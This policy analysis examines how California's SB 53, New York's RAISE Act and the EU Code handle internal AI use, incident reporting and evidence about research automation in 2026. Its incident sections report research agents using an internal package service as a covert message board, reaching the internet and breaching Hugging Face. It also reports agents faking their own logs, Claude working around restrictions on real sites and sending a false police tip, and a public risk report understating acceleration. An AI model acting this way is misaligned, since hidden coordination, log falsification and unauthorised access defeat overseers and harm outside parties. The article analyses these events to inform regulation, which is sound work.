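In the EU, Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture". One listed indicator is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, so it should include contractors. Because it is only one example in a list of indicators, it is weaker than a direct ban on retaliation. The list also includes anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns.

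The EU's whistleblower directive separately protects people who report breaches of EU law and, as LawAI notes, their family members. Someone reporting on a model the company has never released would therefore face the dispute over whether the AI Act covers such models. An engineer in San Francisco might also find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

### Can the receiving offices make use of the reports?

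Neither SB 53 nor New York's act requires officials to read the internal-use summaries. In California, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers, but its only express duties about the summaries are to set up a channel for receiving them and to keep them secure. Officials in both states will presumably read what they receive, but neither act requires them to analyse it, compare it with earlier summaries or reply.

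California planned for few people to handle the reports. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up its two reporting channels, out of 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the whole office.

Two people would probably have enough time to read the summaries, since they would receive only 24 a year if six large developers filed every quarter. Understanding them would be harder. If a company writes that monitoring software checks everything its agents do, a reader would need to know how often the software misses misbehaviour in tests, whether the agents can tell when it is running, and what happens after it raises an alarm. The company would have to supply those details, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand them. LawAI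 similarly notes that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and recommends that both Cal OES and the Attorney General get access to specialists.

The budget proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. This matches an estimate in the Senate's floor analysis for a mix of lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. The estimate seems to be based on an earlier version of the bill, because it includes the cost of setting up reporting channels and reviewing incident reports, which later became Cal OES's job. According to the budget committee's agenda, nobody had estimated Cal OES's own costs when the bill passed, because the amendments came so late. Most of California's SB 53 staff may therefore be in a department with no clear right to see the summaries.

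Cal OES could draw on other staff. According to another California Legislature analysis, its cybersecurity centre asked for two temporary employees with technical AI expertise to write a guide on sharing information about cyber threats. They could probably also help with a summary about AI agents and monitoring, but their positions are only for writing the guide and end when it is finished.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee in September 2026. Marc Gilman, its deputy director, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for judging whether a company has filed the right documents, but the office will also need people who have worked with AI agents to judge whether one could defeat a company's monitoring.

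It should be able to pay for them, because the act makes large frontier developers cover its costs in proportional shares. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's Attorney General also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Unlike the lawyers in California, this unit clearly can receive the summaries.

The EU's AI Office receives test results and samples in the Model Report, and it can ask for many more samples and test a released model itself. An expert there could use this material to check a company's claim about a model's research ability, whereas a California official would have only the company's summary.

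### When the clocks start

The deadlines range from one day to a year. Some run from an event, such as a release or the discovery of an incident, and others follow the calendar.

| Document | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary, California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The calendar |
| Internal-use summary, New York | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | The calendar |
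| Critical safety incident, California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| Critical safety incident, New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| Safety framework, EU Code | Five business days | The company formally approves the framework or an update |
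| Model Report, EU Code | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | The company places the model on the EU market |
| Updated Model Report, EU Code | Five business days after approval; at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | A change that undermines the last report, or the calendar |
| Serious incident, EU Code | Two, five, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
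| Annual report by the state | From 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York | The calendar |

No event inside the company triggers an internal-use summary, and the laws do not limit how old an assessment can be when the company summarises it.

California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer "discovers" it. That moment is clear for an injury, but less clear for a model that deceives its developer, because the deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might investigate for a month before reaching that conclusion, then argue that it discovered the incident only at the end. That argument is harder to make under New York's law, where the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. The AI incidents of 2026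 tested California's wording before New York's came into force.

The developer must send the 24-hour report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles the other reports. Both states' offices might receive their own reports later.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on what happened. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The duty applies once the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

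The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody is hurt. In California and New York, a company would usually not have to report such a harmless case. The Code's text covers incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, but the dispute over the AI Act's scope could limit enforcement.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim Model Report when it releases a model and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify accepting the model's risks and describe material changes in the overall risk. It need not describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, so the AI Office could receive this information three weeks after customers get the model.

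Updates can take longer. A company must complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that one is necessary, then send it within five business days of approving it. If the company deliberately changes a model that customers will receive, however, it must finish the update before making the change available. The "reasonable amount of time" rule still applies when the company makes the same change only for its own researchers.

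### How much can change before anyone reads the report?

The length of task that AI can do can be used to estimate how much these delays matter. Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and record the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 they found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> in *t* months. The table applies this rate to a model that could do ten-hour tasks when the company tested it.

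| Age of the information | Growth in task length | Length of task the newest model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times | 10.2 hours |
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 11 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 hours |

The deadlines for incidents are short enough that AI capabilities change little before a report is due. But between two quarterly summaries, the length of task AI can complete grows from a little over one working day to more than two. After a year, it is two and a half working weeks.

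Information in a quarterly summary can be more than three months old. Suppose a company tests its models in mid-February and summarises the results at the end of March. The state gets no newer results until the next summary arrives at the end of June. By then the February results are four and a half months old, and the length of task that models can complete has grown about 2.4 times since the tests. With monthly filing, which some reformers want, the results could be up to two and a half months old and the growth about 1.6 times. With annual filing, the results could be 13 and a half months old and the growth about 13 times.

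In the EU, if a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and then takes the full 15 business days to send its Model Report, the AI Office receives the report nearly five months after internal use began. In that time, the length of task that the best models can do would grow by a factor of about 2.5. When the AI Office reads the report, the company might already be using its next model.

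These figures depend on the trend continuing and on a company's internal models following it. They also measure only ability, mostly on software tasks with checkable answers, so a tenfold increase in task length does not mean research goes ten times faster. A model that succeeds half the time may still need a person to find its mistakes, and a company may decide not to give it the work.

The calculation is more useful for judging how long a safety argument holds. If a company tells the state in March that its agents cannot do anything dangerous before a person checks their work, its argument may depend on how much the agents can do alone between checks, and that amount could nearly double by the end of June.

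Direct measures of research automation can change even faster. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, grew more than 25-fold between February and September 2026. A company that filed in February and then waited six months or more would have missed most of that change, and even one that filed every quarter would have had only two or three chances to report it. Permissions can change faster still. A company can tell the state that a person approves each training run, and a manager can let agents start them without approval the next day.

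## How did the reporting laws fare in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of several outside organisations. California's emergency officials have said they learned of these break-ins because the companies chose to disclose them, not because the law required it. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so they probably would not have required reports either.

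### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began inside OpenAI in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages to closed test environments. Agents began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May one had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board.

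OpenAI then tested its models on a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that got stuck searched for the answers online, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The internal research model carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also copied some private test data. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

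Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had apparently attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company linked its own agents to the attack. It notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

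Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that nobody reported in these cases. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, which took over one of OpenAI's research clusters and parts of Hugging Face's systems. But loss of control and tampering with a model's weights count only if someone dies or is injured. The theft of some test answers also fell far short of a catastrophe as the act defines it.

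The remaining kind, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. LawAI thinks the attack may have met parts of this definition but is much less sure that it met all of them. The deception itself seems likely, because METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion covers tests of whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit flaws in software, so the exclusion does not apply to it, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes that kind of test. The secret messages had also started in May, during training.

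The most doubtful element is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that its agents were trying to get test answers and took only limited private data. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about what such agents can now do. The act gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so a reasonable official could have decided either way.

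California decided that the incident was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't explain how Cal OES had applied the deception clause. At the same hearing, OpenAI's witness declined to give a legal classification of the incident because the company was still investigating. METR's findings about the faked logs came out 16 days after the hearing. The legislators' briefing, California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception.

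### Would a report have come in time?

If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If the 15 days had started with the alarm on 19 July, they would have ended on 3 August, nearly two weeks after OpenAI made the attack public. If they had started in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

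An early report could have been useful, but OpenAI had a good argument against the earlier date. In late May it had seen messages between agents and some forbidden internet access but had not yet understood either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. If a deadline starts with discovery, a company that has the evidence but hasn't recognised it is under little pressure to report.

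The report might not have contained much either. Besides the question about internal use, the form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text from Counsel Stack. OpenAI's voluntary account has a dated timeline and extracts from the agents' reasoning. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

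Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they looked only at the 18 days from 26 June and agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards and response had been adequate. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

### Anthropic's cases and OpenAI's pause

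OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it reported that Claude had got into the production systems of three organisations. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no access. Anthropic's witness explained at the August hearing that Claude had not broken out of the environment. No one was hurt, and Claude does not seem to have deceived Anthropic, so the incidents fit none of the four kinds. One of the models involved was also not a frontier model.

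Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

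In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53 did not forbid the delay. The act is concerned with deception of the developer, but the tip deceived the police, and a message marked as spam is hard to connect with a catastrophe. Even if the incident had been reportable, the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic found it.

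After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it dealt with the problem. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. SB 53 does not require developers to report a pause, however serious the reason.

The table sets the three main events against the four kinds of incident.

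| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's October cases | OpenAI's September event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Damage far too small | Damage far too small | No reported damage |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Control arguably lost, but no reported injury | Control arguably lost in part, but no reported injury | Control arguably lost in part, but no reported injury |
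| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception likely; higher risk arguable | Working around a restriction need not involve deception; higher risk doubtful | Depends on how the model gained access, and on the risk |

The requirement of death or injury matters much more in these cases than the evaluation exclusion. The exclusion applies only to deception in tests designed to elicit it, so it doesn't determine the outcome of any of them.

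### Did the EU's rules apply?

The EU Code's reporting duty fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's, because a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is injured. Agents had gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, which would probably count as serious. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July.

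The two models involved raise different legal questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by then, the exemption for testing before release no longer applied, and OpenAI probably had to report that model's part in the attack. The internal research model did most of the damage, but whether the AI Act covers it depends on how the dispute over unreleased models is resolved. In theory, a company could have to report the smaller part of an attack but not the larger, though it could hardly describe the smaller part honestly without mentioning the rest.

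The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July might also count as serious breaches, if the models were on the EU market. The false police tip almost certainly would not. OpenAI's September event involved a research model and no reported harm to anyone outside the company, so a duty to report it seems unlikely. The hijacking of the German website had the clearest European victim, but any duty to report it would depend on which model the agents were running and how serious the damage was.

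It isn't publicly known whether any company filed a serious-incident report with the AI Office about these events. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect such reports. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on models until 2 August, after the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack had passed.

### What officials and companies said afterwards

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it. Mission Local reported that he now considered the loss of SB 1047, his earlier and tougher bill, a mistake, and quoted him as saying he believed it would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed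 SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the act was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair reading, but the Hugging Face attack was not a routine breach. Snow himself had told legislators that these incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own.

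OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in a LinkedIn post on 21 August. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company had lobbied against the act a year earlier and was the first major AI company to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

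This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's three break-ins. It would not have covered the false police tip, which bypassed nobody's security, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party. Yet a model that defeats its developer's controls is precisely what a regulator of internal use would worry about. A duty to monitor would give the state information only if the company also had to report what it found.

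The request may also have suited OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 about burdens on small developers. The concern about smaller rivals would be weaker if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

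At the hearing, Anthropic's witness asked whether the law's computing threshold was too high, given that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Then, on 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026).

Meanwhile, other officials used their ordinary investigative powers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry into the attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)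 reported. Alabama can use a subpoena to demand specific records, a power SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES. But Alabama knew what to ask about only because OpenAI had already disclosed the incident.

### The public record of SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the companies and Cal OES can tell whether the developers have filed their internal-use summaries. On a quarterly schedule, each large developer should have sent about three by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Snow said Cal OES "can receive" the summaries but did not say whether it had received any. Bauer-Kahan asked him directly whether any reports had come in through the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and did not say yes or no. She had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

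The schedules are not public either, because the act does not require developers or Cal OES to publish them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but the exemption does not clearly prevent Cal OES from announcing how many summaries it has received, or from how many companies. A count would be enough to answer Bauer-Kahan's question and would reveal nothing about any model.

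The state's first annual report doesn't have to mention the summaries. It could also leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, if Cal OES still thinks it was not a critical safety incident.

In August, seven months after the act took effect, Cal OES was still writing standard procedures for handling reports, according to Snow. He said his staff had briefed developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's incidents and planned more meetings. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, has since joined the office. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

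At least one group has publicly accused a company of breaking the act. In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. Because OpenAI had released the model and published the framework, outsiders could compare its promises with its actions. They have much less to compare when a company uses a model only internally.

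No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The lack of public information is stronger evidence here than it is for the summaries, because the Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty, and lawsuits are normally public. Bonta's inquiry could still lead to a penalty. Cal OES's view is that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, but the company could still be fined if its handling of the tests broke a promise in its own framework.

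## What have outsiders learned about research automation by other routes?

In 2026 the public learned far more about research automation from an evaluator's visit to Anthropic, a share prospectus and companies' own publications than from any report the law required. Companies released most of this information voluntarily. The prospectus was partly an exception, because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

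### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team examined whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of the acceleration came from AI. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed the team test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and staff use of AI, and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

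METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

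Outsiders could hardly have found this by watching product launches. METR knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could include models that Anthropic never released in the timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. The data on internal models rule out that explanation. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell California when its staff began using a model.

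Other reasonable choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), there was some disagreement within the team.

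The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which software can grade. Progress on messier work, such as choosing a research direction, may have accelerated less.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

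The speed-up from AI is therefore smaller than "twice as fast" suggests. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so the speed-up from AI is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The difference could matter for Anthropic's threshold, which compares the current pace with both the past rate and the rate the company would expect without much AI help. On these rough figures, Anthropic would meet the threshold on the first comparison but not on the second.

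Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from better techniques as well as larger training runs. If the runs grow no faster than before, techniques must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, she uses a range of two to three times.
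2. Finding techniques takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With computing power unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

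Cotra's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double progress lies between Redwood Research's estimate of fivefold and Anthropic's of fortyfold. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but these reports are weak evidence given METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic's staff survey.

METR's report changed some informed opinions. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who has long researched this question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He thought the doubling ruled out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep extra labour from achieving much. He still considered it plausible that this shortage would slow research later.

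METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". These findings give outsiders a rough idea of how autonomous AI research is, but don't show which actions the agents may take without approval.

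### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster.

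The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore check part of the case for the doubling, but they have to trust METR on what caused it and whether it will continue. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have drawn different conclusions from the same documents.

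Anthropic's reason is credible, because a competitor that knew which methods had produced the gains could copy them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company described its arrangement with METR as a way around this problem. Evaluators get deep access and publish their conclusions, while details of computing power and training stay private. Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the field is not ready to rely on evaluators' judgement. Auditors need settled methods and standard claims to check, and research on the risk of losing control of AI does not have these yet.

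An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared without redactions, even though its terms were worse for METR and allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the August risk report, which may have contained less that a competitor could use. With more access, METR could reach a better-informed judgement, but it could publish less of the evidence.

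Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The August risk report and the ban on false statements

In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. In its November assessment, METR found such an acceleration.

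The August report covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added a sentence that the public version left out, saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

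METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". This correction came nearly four months after the period the report covered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

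SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, not about the speed of research. But Anthropic's statement appeared in a risk report and supported a "low" rating, so the Attorney General could argue that it was part of a statement about risk. That argument would be harder to make if the same sentence had appeared in a recruitment advertisement.

The next difficulty is showing that the statement was false or misleading. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is below the threshold of two. A true statement can still mislead if it omits an important doubt, and Anthropic didn't mention that the true figure might be above two. It is less clear whether this omission was material. It mattered to anyone following the threshold, but METR, which saw the private version, still agreed that the risk was low.

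Anthropic could also rely on the act's good-faith exception, since its central estimate was below two and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. The ban on misstating compliance with a legal framework would not help the state either, because the research threshold is in Anthropic's voluntary policy. So the gap probably did not violate SB 53. A larger gap might violate it, for example if a company privately estimated a threefold acceleration but published "less than two" to support a low risk rating.

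California would have struggled to find the gap in any case, because Cal OES has no express power to demand the private version. METR found it because Anthropic let it read both versions.

### Why Anthropic told investors

Outsiders have also learned about research automation from Anthropic's Form S-1, the public registration statement that a US company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan in the October version. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it did not achieve this.

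The company then updated the filing several times. An amendment at the start of November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That week, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

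Securities law can bring out facts that AI law keeps confidential, because the two apply different tests. The summary that SB 53 requires a company to send the state is confidential and covers only its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The test under US securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. Research automation can meet that test even if it endangers no one, because it affects costs, competition and how soon the next product arrives. For Anthropic, meeting the threshold also led to further safety commitments, which cost money.

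The penalties are also much larger than under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and the damages can reach the price they paid for their shares. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

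But securities law requires a company only to answer the questions on the form and add whatever is necessary to make the answers accurate, which can leave out things investors would like to know. Anthropic had published a threshold and told investors it might soon meet it, so it would have risked misleading them if it had met the threshold and said nothing. A company that had never set a threshold would have had no such announcement to make, and might have written only that AI helps its engineers, which investors already know.

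The law also misses developers that stay private and raise money from a few large investors, and foreign companies that sell no securities to the American public. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are listed in the United States, but they earn most of their money from advertising. A change in the speed of AI research that would be vital to Anthropic's investors might therefore not be material to theirs, or the companies might mention it only in a general sentence about AI investment.

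Listed companies must keep filing regular reports and updating the main risks they disclose, so outsiders can keep learning from these filings after the shares go on sale. The filings will probably show that something important has happened but include few of the measurements behind it. Outsiders learned from the November announcement that Anthropic expected a doubling, but not how much of the research AI did or what its agents were allowed to do.

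### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 percent for the correct piece, and a loss of 0.5 to about 61 percent.

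Under the usual scaling laws, loss follows a curve of the form *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *C* is computing power, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above *E*, so loss falls by less each time.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the scaling laws suggested a slowdown. This is strong evidence that something changed in OpenAI's training. It does not mean that research went seven times faster, because loss and research speed are different quantities. The cause could be a better design, better data, AI help or some combination of these, and the curve does not show which.

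OpenAI's record is therefore useful evidence about the speed-up, but it can't replace an assessment like METR's. Outsiders also saw the earliest part of the change only many months after it happened. OpenAI published the record voluntarily, and no rule requires it to publish another.

### System cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually on release. Some recent cards from Anthropic have included estimates of how much faster its models are improving. Mowshowitz cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a later card for a Haiku model. METR's figure of 1.9 times came from adding newer internal models. The cards gave readers an early sign of the trend, but each was out of date once the company was using better models.

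Cards can also report how well a model does research tasks. Anthropic's models score near the top of the scale on these tests, so the company has relied more on how fast its models improve overall. It still has to decide how much of that improvement came from AI.

The public had to take Anthropic's word for what caused an earlier jump in AI progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved had told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time gave them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. Some outside reviewers received more information.

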